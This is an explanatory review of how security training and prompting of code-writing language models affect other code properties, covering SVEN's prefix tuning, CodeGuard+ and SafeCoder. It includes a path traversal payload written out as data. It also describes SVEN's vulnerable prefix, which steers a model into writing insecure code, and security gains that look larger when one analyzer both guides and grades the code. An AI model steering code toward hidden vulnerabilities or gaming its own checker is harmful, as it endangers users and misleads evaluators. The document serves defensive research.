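# How security training and security prompts affect other properties of AI-written code

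## Security hardening, its possible side effects, and how they are measured

Security hardening is any training, steering or prompting meant to make a code model (a language model that writes computer programs) produce code with fewer vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner never intended. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced the term in this sense and added the condition that the hardened model should write working programs as well as before.

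Hardening can affect more than whether a program works and resists attack. It can also change whether the program copes with a missing file, or how easy the code is for another programmer to read. These changes are evidence about what the model has learned. If the model has become more careful in general, its code should improve in ways unrelated to security. If it has learned only to avoid certain dangerous constructions, the rest of its code should stay the same. Hardening may also damage the model.

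Better models have not removed the need for hardening. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mention security. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on 25.1% of tasks.

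### Why code models write vulnerable code

Path traversal is an ordinary example of a vulnerability. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CWE-22*, describes a social networking site that keeps each user's profile as a file in one directory. The program takes a user name from the visitor, appends it to the directory name and opens the file. If the visitor enters "../../../etc/passwd", the program opens the system's password file instead of a profile, because each "../" means one directory up. The program works correctly on ordinary names such as "alice", so its developer has no occasion to notice the flaw and a normal test suite doesn't expose it.

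Code models learn from large collections of public code by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, so they pick up common patterns whether or not they are safe. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) reports that even the cleaned version of the Stack v2, a large training collection, holds millions of code versions that lack later fixes, thousands of which contain known vulnerabilities. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) checked 113,811 Python functions from another collection with Bandit, a static analyzer, which searches code for suspect patterns without running it. Bandit flagged 6,965 functions, about 6%, some of them wrongly. They then trained one small model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones. On a database lookup, the first model's code put the user name straight into the query, while the second's used safe placeholders. Most of the other outputs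 were too broken to judge, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), which examines generated code, similarly concludes that models tend to reproduce insecure patterns common in their training data.

Later training may add to the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that the field's focus on training agents to pass tests could be one cause. Their benchmark does not compare training methods, but its results by weakness type are consistent with this explanation. The agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the risk was a memory error, but in only 0.7% where it was exposure of information. Competent programmers check array bounds anyway, whereas nobody had told the agents which data to withhold. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents secure code "as a side effect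 of writing it well". If good programming does improve security, security training might also improve the general quality of code.

Models' ignorance of secure-coding principles explains rather little of the insecure code they write. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on 6,382 questions about these principles, and the lowest average score on any of the three rule catalogues was 86.2%. Yet one of the four, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 41.2% of 119 short programming tasks. Much of hardening therefore consists of getting a model to apply principles it can already state.

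### Three ways to intervene

One way to harden a model is to change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can continue training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, or reward the model for code that passes a security check. For path traversal, the pairs would show file-handling functions before and after someone added a check on the path. He and Vechev collected 803 such pairs across nine weakness types. In one pair, a function turns user-written text into a web page, and the repaired version differs only in passing the text through an escaping function first.

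Other methods steer the model as it generates and leave its weights unchanged. Prefix tuning, which He and Vechev used, trains a short sequence of vectors and places it before the input. Constrained decoding intervenes more directly, using software to adjust the probabilities of the next token so that forbidden constructions cannot appear or required ones must.

The easiest intervention is to change the prompt. A security reminder is a sentence that asks for secure code without changing the task. A prompt can also include specific requirements, such as resolving every file path before opening it. Patir and colleagues put repair after generation in a separate category, in which a tool inspects a draft and the model revises it. If the model receives the tool's findings as text, this process also amounts to changing the prompt.

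Side effects depend on the hardening method. Changing a model's weights affects everything it writes afterwards, including code no attacker will reach, such as a sorting routine. A learned prefix does the same, but only while it is attached. A prompt does not change the model, so if prompted code gets worse, the cause cannot be lasting damage to the model.

### What counts as spillover

Spillover is a change, good or bad, in a code property that neither the training data nor the prompt named or rewarded. It is measured by scoring that property on code written for the same set of tasks before and after the security training or prompt is applied, and taking the difference.

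The targets of hardening include everything mentioned in the prompt or counted in the reward. If a prompt requests secure code "with proper error handling", better error handling is a target. If a reward combines a clean security scan with passing tests, a higher pass rate is also a target. A general security reminder covers every kind of vulnerability, so no security improvement it produces is spillover. If a model is trained on nine weakness types, however, an improvement on a tenth would be spillover.

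Training pairs can also teach a model things that nobody intended. Programmers often tidy code in the same edit that repairs a vulnerability. If the repaired versions are consistently tidier, the model learns tidiness directly from the data. For this reason, He and Vechev removed refactoring and unrelated edits from their pairs by hand. They also penalised departures from the original model on the unchanged parts of each program, so functional correctness stays stable by design.

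### Three explanations for a change

Broad carefulness is the hypothesis that hardening makes the model more careful in general, which also improves qualities that the training or prompt doesn't mention. Pattern avoidance is the hypothesis that hardening only teaches the model to avoid or replace particular vulnerable constructions. Degradation is a loss of general coding ability caused by hardening, and it can look like better security when broken code triggers no warnings.

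| Where to look | Broad carefulness | Pattern avoidance | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bugs | Fewer | About the same, plus some new ones where a replacement does not fit the task | More, in all kinds of tasks |
| Weakness types absent from training | Fewer vulnerabilities in working code | No change, unless the same repair happens to cover them | No gain in working code, though fewer warnings overall |
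| Error handling unrelated to attack | Better | No change | Worse or erratic |
| Code with no attack surface (no outsider's input reaches it) | Better | No change, or pointless checks | Worse |
| Length | Somewhat longer nearly everywhere | Longer mainly where a check goes in | Shorter or longer |

The row for code with no attack surface is the most informative, because a model that only avoids dangerous constructions has nothing to avoid there, so its output should not change. Length is the least informative, because degraded output can be a short stub or long and repetitive. When asked for a function that runs a shell command, one of Xia and Alalfi's small models wrote the same two lines 54 times.

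A fall in the pass rate can come from pattern avoidance as well as from degradation of the model. In one test by Patir and colleagues, a model criticised its own encryption code and rewrote it with a more modern encryption mode, which made the decryption prescribed by the task fail. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave models a static analyzer's alerts while the models wrote web servers. One alert flagged a network setting that the task required, and the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Neither intervention changed the weights, so degradation cannot explain these failures. The location of new failures helps to distinguish the two causes, because failures from pattern avoidance should cluster around security-relevant constructions, while degradation should also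 affect sorting and arithmetic.

### A constructed example

The following Python code is invented for illustration. The task is to load a report by a name that the user supplies. Each report is stored as a file in JSON, a common text format for data.

```python
import json, os

REPORT_DIR = "/srv/app/reports"   # a real directory, not a link

# Version A: written plainly
def load_report(n):
    p = os.path.join(REPORT_DIR, n)
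    f = open(p)
    return json.load(f)

# Version B: only a path check added
def load_report(n):
    p = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(REPORT_DIR, n))
    if not p.startswith(REPORT_DIR + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    f = open(p)
    return json.load(f)

# Version C: the path check and general care
class ReportError(Exception):
    """A report is missing or unreadable."""

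def load_report(report_name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(REPORT_DIR, report_name))
    if not path.startswith(REPORT_DIR + os.sep):
        raise ValueError("report name leaves the report directory")
    try:
        with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as report_file:
            return json.load(report_file)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        raise ReportError(f"no report named {report_name!r}") from None
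    except ValueError as error:
        raise ReportError(f"{report_name!r} is not valid JSON") from error
```

The check in versions B and C resolves every "../" and then compares the result with the permitted directory. It resembles the repair in GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, which documents a rule in the static analyzer CodeQL. The published repair checks only whether the resolved path starts with the permitted directory's path, without a closing separator, so if "images" is permitted, it would also admit a neighbouring directory called "images-old". The check in versions B and C adds the separator.

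| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests with existing, well-formed reports | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attack test that requests a JSON file outside the directory | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Static analyzer with a path rule | Alert, if the scanned code shows that the name comes from a user | No alert, if the rule recognises the check | No alert, if the rule recognises the check |
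| Tests with a missing or malformed report | Python's default error | Python's default error | An error that names the report and the problem |
| Cyclomatic complexity (number of independent paths) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lines in the function | 4 | 6 | 11 |

Every security measure distinguishes version A from the other two, but none distinguishes B from C. A model that had learned only to insert path checks would therefore get the same security score as one that had become careful. The tests with missing and malformed files do distinguish B from C, but a benchmark can include them fairly only if the task states what should happen in those cases. It would also help to add a companion task that asks for the same function with the file name fixed in the code and no user input. On that task, a careful model should still handle a missing file, while a model that had learned only to insert path checks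 should write version A.

Care and security can also conflict. In MITRE's example, the program responds to a missing profile by printing the file's full path, which is itself a weakness because it reveals the server's directory structure to an attacker. Version C prints only the name the user typed.

### Measuring correctness and security

The usual measure of functional correctness is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all functional tests. The general form, pass@*k*, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass, the estimate is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) counts the ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *k* = 1, this equals *c*/*n*. The benchmark's result is the average of the estimates over all tasks, and it depends on how thorough the tests are.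 Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that pass@*k* dropped by up to 19.3% to 28.9% when researchers multiplied the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, by 80.

The joint score is the share of tasks whose program is both functionally correct and secure. Papers call it secure-pass@1, sec-pass@1, func-sec@1 or FUNCASEC. If *s* of the *n* programs written for a task pass both the functional and security tests, the task's score is *s*/*n*. If *c* of the programs are functionally correct, *s*/*c* is the share of working programs that are secure. The two figures can move in opposite directions. When Patir and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B criticise and rewrite its own answers, the secure share of its working programs rose from 59.8% to 75.9%. But the share of programs that worked (pass@1) fell from 68.9% to 48.7%, and the joint score fell from 41.2% to 37.0%. The joint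 score's main weakness is that a program that fails one functional test counts the same as an empty file. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) keeps the strict score as its main result and adds a second score that gives partial credit for the functional tests passed.

Static analyzers are the easiest way to estimate security. Bandit parses Python code and applies security checks to its structure, Semgrep matches rules that follow the syntax of the source, and CodeQL can trace data from a user's request to the point where the program opens a file. All three work best at finding dangerous code that is present, and *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

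Lunghi and colleagues measured how many insecure programs the analyzers Semgrep and Bandit miss. On a benchmark called SecEvalPlus, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs. On RiskyPy, whose designers chose tasks that set off alerts, the analyzers caught 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs but also flagged a large part of the secure ones, so an alert was barely more informative than a guess from the base rate. Results also vary by analyzer. Kadam cites a comparison on the same generated code in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) documents that analyzers often pass code that turns out to be insecure when run.

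Measured security gains are less reliable when the same tool both guides the model and grades its code. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiments on RiskyPy, analyzer guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate language-model judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two. The judge agreed with one human expert on 74% of a sample and with another on 72%, so the exact count is uncertain, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

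Security tests that run attacks avoid much of this, because they execute the program and observe the result. Wu and colleagues accepted a test only if the attack succeeded against the vulnerable version and failed against the repaired one, while the functional tests passed on both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable program as comments and required the security test to still fail, which exposes tests that only search the program's text. The main weakness of attack tests is coverage, since they show only that particular attacks fail. An empty program also passes them all, so they mean little without functional tests.

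A test that inspects only the program's output can give a misleading result even when the attack is well chosen. Given "../../../etc/passwd", version A opens the password file but then stops with an error because the file is not JSON. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair of programs that returned the same empty result under attack. Only a record of the execution showed that one had tried to reach the file and the other had refused. The paper also reports a program that joined the user's path to a base directory, which looks like a defence. But Python's join function discards the base when the user's path is absolute, so an absolute path made the program list the contents of a system directory.

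### Proxies for readability and maintainability

No test can determine whether code is readable, so researchers use proxies. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through code and rises with each branch. Error handling consists largely of branches, so version C scores worst of the three. The Maintainability Index combines this count with the number of lines and a measure of how many operators and operands the code contains. Kadam cites one study in which the two metrics moved in opposite directions, and another, on 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, in which complexity metrics added little information once size was held constant. Version C would score better on a linter, which counts violations of style rules, because it closes its file, but a linter cannot measure whether a name is apt.

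Some researchers ask a language model to grade readability instead. In one evaluation that Kadam reviews, such grades correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These models also change their scores when someone renames variables or adds comments. This is a problem for research on hardening because a hardened model may well write comments about security, and the grading model could reward the comments alone. Human review remains the standard, but it is expensive. Kadam found that only 70 of 628 studies measured, by any method, a quality they had not set out to improve.

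## SVEN: steering a code model with learned prefixes

SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, was the first method to apply prefix tuning to code security. Its security training uses only the characters or lines that a programmer changed to repair a vulnerability. If such narrow training improved code quality in general, that would be strong evidence that it made the model more careful in general. He and Vechev reported a large gain in security and almost no loss of correctness, but a study published the following year found that much of the code counted as secure did not work.

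### The training pairs

He and Vechev took candidate pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from three existing collections of GitHub commits (recorded changes to a program's code). They inspected the candidates by hand and found many useless. One commit had entered a collection as a path traversal fix because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", although it only changed a directory name. Another made a real repair, but with a routine that exists only in the network tool tcpdump, so a model could not reuse the repair elsewhere.

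The 803 pairs that remained contain 1,606 functions, 760 in Python and 846 in C or C++. They cover nine weakness types.

| Weakness type | What goes wrong | Functions | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | User text alters a database command | 408 | Python |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | The program reads past the end of an array | 290 | C/C++ |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | User text alters a system command | 212 | Mostly Python |
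| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | The program uses a pointer that points to nothing | 156 | C/C++ |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | The program uses memory it has already released | 128 | C/C++ |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A file path leaves the permitted directory | 114 | Both |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | The program writes past the end of an array | 112 | C/C++ |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | User text runs as a script in a web page | 100 | Mostly Python |
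| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | A number grows too large for its type | 86 | C/C++ |

He and Vechev also trained on all 15,207 pairs from the commits in the three collections. The resulting code was less secure and less often correct than with the 803 selected pairs.

### Two prefixes and a mask

A language model computes a set of internal vectors for each token it reads and uses the vectors of all earlier tokens to predict the next one. The vectors of a learned prefix don't correspond to any actual text, but the model uses them like any others, so they influence everything it writes.

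SVEN trains one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code. For CodeGen-2.7B, an open 2.7-billion-parameter code model, each prefix has the length of eight tokens and amounts to about 0.1% of the model's size. Training took about an hour. To harden the model, a developer attaches the secure prefix and discards the other. The vulnerable prefix provides a contrast during training, and He and Vechev also used it to test how insecure they could make a model's code.

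A mask limits the security training to the code that the fix changed. It assigns each token of a function a 1 if the fix changed it and a 0 if not. In the web page example from the training data, the repaired function wraps the user's text in a call to `markupsafe.escape`, and a character-by-character comparison marks only the added call. But the fix removed nothing, so the same comparison would mark no tokens in the vulnerable function, and the vulnerable prefix would have nothing to learn from it. He and Vechev therefore marked only the changed characters in repaired functions but whole changed lines in vulnerable ones. Marking every token of every function gave the weakest results of all the masks they tried.

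### The loss function

Training adjusts the prefixes to minimise SVEN's loss, which measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour and has three terms. Let *c* be the label of the training function (secure or vulnerable) and ¬*c* the opposite label. P_c(x_t) is the probability that the model assigns to x_t, the function's token number *t*, given the prefix for *c* and the preceding tokens. P_0(x_t) is the same probability without a prefix, and m_t is the mask's value at token *t*.

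```
L_LM = − Σ_t  m_t · log P_c(x_t)
L_CT = − Σ_t  m_t · log [ P_c(x_t) / ( P_c(x_t) + P_¬c(x_t) ) ]
L_KL =   Σ_t  (1 − m_t) · KL( P_c ‖ P_0 ), taken at position t

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL
```

The language modelling term, L_LM, raises the probability of the changed tokens under the matching prefix. Training on a repaired function makes the call to `markupsafe.escape` more likely under the secure prefix, while training on the vulnerable version makes the line without that call more likely under the vulnerable prefix.

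With that term alone, both prefixes could give a token the same high probability. The contrastive term, L_CT, pushes the two probabilities apart. If both prefixes give the escaping call a probability of 0.6, L_CT is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If the vulnerable prefix gives it only 0.2, L_CT falls to −log(0.75), or about 0.29.

The third term, L_KL, applies only to code that the repair left unchanged, and penalises a prefix for changing the model's predictions there. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

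For CodeGen-2.7B, He and Vechev set the contrastive weight w_CT to 4 and the divergence weight w_KL to 1.6. Raising w_CT reduced functional correctness considerably, and raising w_KL weakened the control over security. They concede that the divergence term is "only an indirect proxy" for correctness. It keeps token probabilities similar, but training never runs a program to check whether it works.

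### What this design predicts

None of these terms rewards clearer variable names, simpler structure or more helpful error messages. The divergence term even discourages such improvements, because if a repaired function has a badly named variable on an unchanged line, the prefix incurs a penalty for shifting the model towards a better name. We should therefore expect pattern avoidance from SVEN, at least for naming and structure.

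Error handling is a partial exception, because some security repairs consist of it. The usual repair for a null pointer dereference is to check whether a memory allocation failed and stop if it did. The training data includes 78 pairs of this type, so extra allocation checks are an intended result of the training rather than a side effect.

In one published example, the task was to allocate a buffer in C and read 100 characters into it. CodeGen-2.7B often used the buffer without checking that the memory allocation had succeeded. With the secure prefix, it added that check and also checked whether the reading function, `fgets`, had failed, which the security test did not require. The second check might reflect general care, but it has the same form as the first: compare a returned pointer with NULL, print an error and exit. The example was also chosen to illustrate what SVEN can do. The paper's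 measurements cover only security and functional correctness, so they cannot show how often such extra checks appeared or whether the code became more readable.

### The original results

He and Vechev tested security on 18 short programming tasks, each of which could lead the model to introduce one of the nine weaknesses. The model wrote 25 completions per task. After removing duplicates and programs that did not compile or parse, they ran a CodeQL query on the rest to check for that task's weakness. The security rate is the share of those programs that the query did not flag, averaged over the tasks and over ten repetitions.

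The secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. On one command injection task, about 2 of the original model's 22 programs were secure, compared with 19 of 20 with the secure prefix. The secure prefix lowered the security rate on only one task, a use-after-free task, by 11.3 percentage points. The effect persisted across 16 small changes to the prompt of a database task, such as misspellings and reworded comments. A plain comment, "The following code is secure", gave no control over the security of this model's code. When He and Vechev trained all the model's weights to respond to such comments, they destroyed its functional correctness and still got no control.

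The prefix did not make the model produce more code that failed to compile or parse. In an average run of 450 completions, about 20 from the original model failed, compared with about 17 from the hardened one, so broken syntax cannot explain the security gain. But the security test never ran the completions, so it could not show whether the ones that compiled did the right thing.

He and Vechev measured functional correctness on HumanEval.

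| Model | Original pass@1 | With secure prefix | With vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.7% | 16.8% | 14.3% |
| SantaCoder-1.3B | 13.8% | 13.2% | 14.1% |

He and Vechev call the reductions minor and conclude that SVEN preserves correctness. This understates the effect on the main model, CodeGen-2.7B, which lost about a sixth of its first-attempt successes. Given 100 attempts per task, it solved 41.0% of tasks instead of 41.6%, so it could still solve nearly as many, but less reliably. The vulnerable prefix also lowered this model's score, so part of the loss may come from attaching any prefix, regardless of its security training.

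### Weakness types outside the training data

To see whether SVEN's effect extended to other weakness types, He and Vechev tested CodeGen-2.7B on two more sets of tasks. On 12 tasks covering four new types, the security rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1%. On 17 tasks covering another 13 types, it rose from 49.1% to 57.3%, with clear gains on five tasks and little change on most of the rest. The rate fell by 19.9 points on one task about file permissions.

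If the model had become more careful in general, the gains should have been more even. Some of the transfer also has a simple explanation. One of the four new types is buffer overflow, which is closely related to the out-of-bounds errors in the training data. Another is unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have prepared. When reading YAML, a common data format, the hardened model tended to replace the dangerous function `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`. The model may have learned to prefer names that sound safe. The training data never uses `safe_load`, but it does contain other functions whose names begin with "safe_", and He and Vechev consider this the likely reason for the replacement.

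The example for hard-coded passwords is harder to trace to a repair learned in training. The original model often wrote the password "admin" directly into the program, whereas the hardened model wrote code that reads the password from a configuration file. But this code compares the user's input directly with the entry in that file, so the file must hold passwords in plain text, which a careful programmer would avoid.

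CodeQL, which He and Vechev used for grading, may also have missed some vulnerabilities in these tests. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) show a SVEN-generated function that rebuilds an object from a login token with Python's pickle module, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code. Bandit flagged the vulnerability, but CodeQL missed it. They explain that the function's error-handling block interrupted CodeQL's tracing of the data.

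### CodeGuard+ and the missing test

Fu, Baker, Ding and Chen (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, tested security and functionality on the same programs. Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 prompts adapted from the two collections that He and Vechev also used. They made the task descriptions more precise, replaced outdated library calls and added unit tests for functionality. For the joint score, a program counts as secure if static analyzers raise no alert.

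By the older measure, SVEN reached a security rate of 71.91% on CodeGuard+. Tessa and colleagues cite its joint score as 29.14%. Fu and colleagues concluded that prefix tuning makes code more secure but less functionally correct. The 43-point gap doesn't measure that loss, because even without a prefix, a weak model writes many secure programs that don't work. Tessa and colleagues suspect that the true joint score is even lower, because other analyzers would probably find vulnerabilities that the benchmark's tools missed.

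The two separate benchmarks each missed the loss for a different reason. HumanEval consists of self-contained exercises that seldom involve databases, system commands or web pages, so the prefix has few chances to insert a repair, right or wrong. It also tests only Python, while more than half of SVEN's training functions are in C or C++. The security tasks do provide those chances, but they counted a program as secure if CodeQL flagged nothing, even when the program did the wrong thing.

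He and Vechev's examples show how this can happen. In one task, the program has to return an array element that the user selects. The original model often didn't check for negative positions, while the hardened model checked both ends of the array and returned 0 if the position was invalid. The original prompt didn't specify what to return in that case, but the CodeGuard+ version of the task requires −1, so the same program would no longer meet the specification. In another task, the original model wrote decimal numbers into a buffer that was too small. The hardened model used a larger buffer but also printed three decimal places instead of the usual six, and CodeQL can't detect whether the user needed the other three.

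Fu and colleagues proposed constrained decoding as an alternative. At each token, the decoding software rules out continuations that would break a stated constraint and steers the search towards text that the constraints require. For path traversal, a constraint could demand a call to `safe_join`, a function that refuses paths outside a given directory. The method needs no training, and they found it more effective than prefix tuning. Combining the two improved security further. Constrained decoding doesn't teach the model to be more careful in general, so other qualities of the code can change only because later tokens have to fit the text that the constraints forced.

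*DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared SVEN with constrained decoding on newer models. On DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, constrained decoding raised the joint score from 57.0% to 76.5%, while SVEN raised it to 61.0%. Programs written with constrained decoding worked about as often as the original model's. Constrained decoding also beat SVEN on two Qwen2.5-Coder models, though by less than a point on the smaller one.

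### SVEN as a baseline in 2026

CodeGen-2.7B is now an old model, and researchers use SVEN mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Unlike the two CodeGuard+ figures, their comparisons give scores on the same tasks with and without the prefix. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, retrained SVEN for six newer models and tested it on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks covering the nine weakness types it was trained on. Huang and colleagues tested four of the same models under a similar protocol. Each cell in the table gives the original model's score, then the score with SVEN. A dash marks a model that Huang and colleagues did not test.

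| Model | pass@1, Wang and colleagues | Joint score, Wang and colleagues | pass@1, Huang and colleagues | Joint score, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 88.8 → 87.3 | 66.5 → 75.8 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 69.6 → 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.2 → 75.1 | 60.0 → 64.0 | 80.9 → 81.0 | 61.9 → 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 82.9 → 68.0 | 57.6 → 49.4 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 57.0 → 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.8 → 91.5 | 66.1 → 75.5 | 91.4 → 85.7 | 68.8 → 68.1 |
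| StarCoder2-3B | 89.4 → 84.0 | 61.2 → 69.4 | – | – |
| StarCoder2-7B | 88.2 → 79.5 | 58.2 → 62.4 | – | – |

In Wang and colleagues' results, SVEN made five of the six models write fewer working programs, but the joint score still rose on five of the six, so the security gain usually outweighed the functional loss. Huang and colleagues found hardly any net benefit on three of their four models. The two groups disagree on whether SVEN raised or lowered pass@1 for both DeepSeek models, although their scores for the original models are close. With 17 tasks, a single task that goes from always working to never working moves the average by about 6 points, so the figures for individual models are not very reliable. SVEN probably makes models write fewer working programs on security-related tasks, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

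Wang and colleagues also ran 12 tasks about weakness types that SVEN's training pairs do not cover. On these tasks, the share of working programs rose by 4.0 to 21.6 percentage points for both Qwen models and both DeepSeek models. General damage to the models should have lowered that share. Failures increased on the trained weakness types and decreased on the others, which fits pattern avoidance better because pattern avoidance should cause failures mainly around the trained repairs.

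The rise itself is harder to explain. It could reflect broad carefulness, but then the secure share of working programs should also have risen. That share rose on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B but fell slightly on the other two models. Practice on real Python and C functions might be enough to produce the rise. Training a prefix on ordinary, non-security edits of the same functions would test that explanation.

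Newer methods generally outperform SVEN. Huang and colleagues report that DeepGuard, which draws its training signal from several of the model's layers rather than just the last, has a joint score on average 11.9% higher than SVEN's in relative terms. Wang and colleagues' method beats SVEN on five of their six models, but SVEN leads 75.5% to 68.2% on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. A prefix also works only with the architecture it was trained for, a practical drawback that *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* points out in its audit of SVEN and two other methods.

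Other recent work treats SVEN as background. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) still cites the rise from 59% to 92% but warns that correctness may suffer. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes SVEN among earlier methods but tests its own method against different ones. Researchers still use SVEN's training pairs, and Wang and colleagues built their method on all 803. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses SafeCoder as its baseline and calls it a second iteration of SVEN. SafeCoder is a later method from He, Vechev and others that changes the model's weights.

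## SafeCoder and later fine-tuning on secure and insecure code pairs

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which adds security training to instruction tuning. In this stage, a developer trains a pretrained model on instructions and good answers so that it follows requests. SafeCoder mixes ordinary training examples with the security ones to preserve the model's general behaviour, whereas SVEN used a penalty. The mixture makes side effects harder to interpret, because ordinary examples can improve a model's code on their own.

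### How SafeCoder works

Each security example consists of an instruction, a secure program and an insecure program that does the same job. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA key. The secure program generates a 2,048-bit key. The insecure one is identical except that its key is 1,024 bits, which is too short to be safe. As in SVEN, a mask limits the training to the tokens that differ between the two programs.

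Let P(o_t) be the probability the model assigns to token *t* of an answer, given the instruction and the preceding tokens, and let m_t be the mask's value at that token. SafeCoder uses three losses.

```
Ordinary answer:    L_std = − Σ_t  log P(o_t)
Secure program:     L_sec = − Σ_t  m_t · log P(o_t)
Insecure program:   L_vul = − Σ_t  m_t · log( 1 − P(o_t) )
```

At each step, the training software draws a random example from the combined data and minimises L_std for an ordinary example or L_sec + L_vul for a security example. L_sec raises the probability of the secure edit, and L_vul, an unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the insecure one. If the model gives the insecure token "1024" a probability of 0.9, L_vul is −log(0.1), or about 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, it is only about 0.11. No term penalises changes from the model's earlier predictions, so only the ordinary examples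 can preserve its other behaviour.

To find security examples, He and colleagues searched 145 million GitHub commits. Keyword and size filters left about 150,000, of which CodeQL could analyse about 25,000. In 1,211 cases, it found a vulnerability before the commit and none after it. Rebalancing and cleaning reduced these to 465 pairs in six languages (counting C and C++ as one), covering 23 weakness types. Cross-site scripting has 76 pairs, SQL injection 67 and unsafe deserialization 66, while incorrect file permissions have only one. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and was prompted to leave out any security features.

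Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268 pairs covering 25 weakness types. SafeCoder duplicated examples of rare combinations of weakness and language until each combination had at least 20 or 40. The ordinary data was much larger, with 33,000 coding exercises for the code models and 18,000 chatbot conversations for the general-purpose models.

### Security and general ability

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested six models on 60 short security tasks, with 100 programs per task. They used CodeQL to look for the task's weakness type in every program that compiled or parsed. As in SVEN's original test, they didn't check whether the programs worked. They had also used CodeQL to select the new training pairs, which may have made the results look better than they were.

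Each cell below gives the score of the pretrained model, then after ordinary instruction tuning, then after instruction tuning with SafeCoder.

| Model | Security rate (%) | HumanEval pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 → 62.9 → 92.1 | 14.9 → 20.4 → 19.4 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 → 68.3 → 93.0 | 21.2 → 30.7 → 28.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 → 66.6 → 91.2 | 28.6 → 36.8 → 35.9 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1 → 69.9 → 90.9 | 51.2 → 48.3 → 46.1 |
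| Llama2-7B | 55.8 → 59.2 → 89.2 | 13.4 → 13.3 → 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 → 63.1 → 89.6 | 27.2 → 35.2 → 33.7 |

Adding SafeCoder slightly reduced the HumanEval scores of all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points, though He and colleagues describe the result as "security-for-free". On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, scores hardly changed for four models, fell 2.7 points for CodeLlama-7B and rose 5.6 points for Phi-2. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by between −2.1 and +3.0 points. These results show no severe loss of ability, but He and colleagues did not measure the code's readability or error handling.

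Four of the six SafeCoder models scored 4.5 to 7.3 points higher on HumanEval than the pretrained models. Ordinary instruction tuning alone produced a larger gain in each of those four cases, so the security training did not improve general coding. Instruction tuning also raised the security rate by 2.8 to 9.6 points despite having no security focus, so general training seems to have helped security a little.

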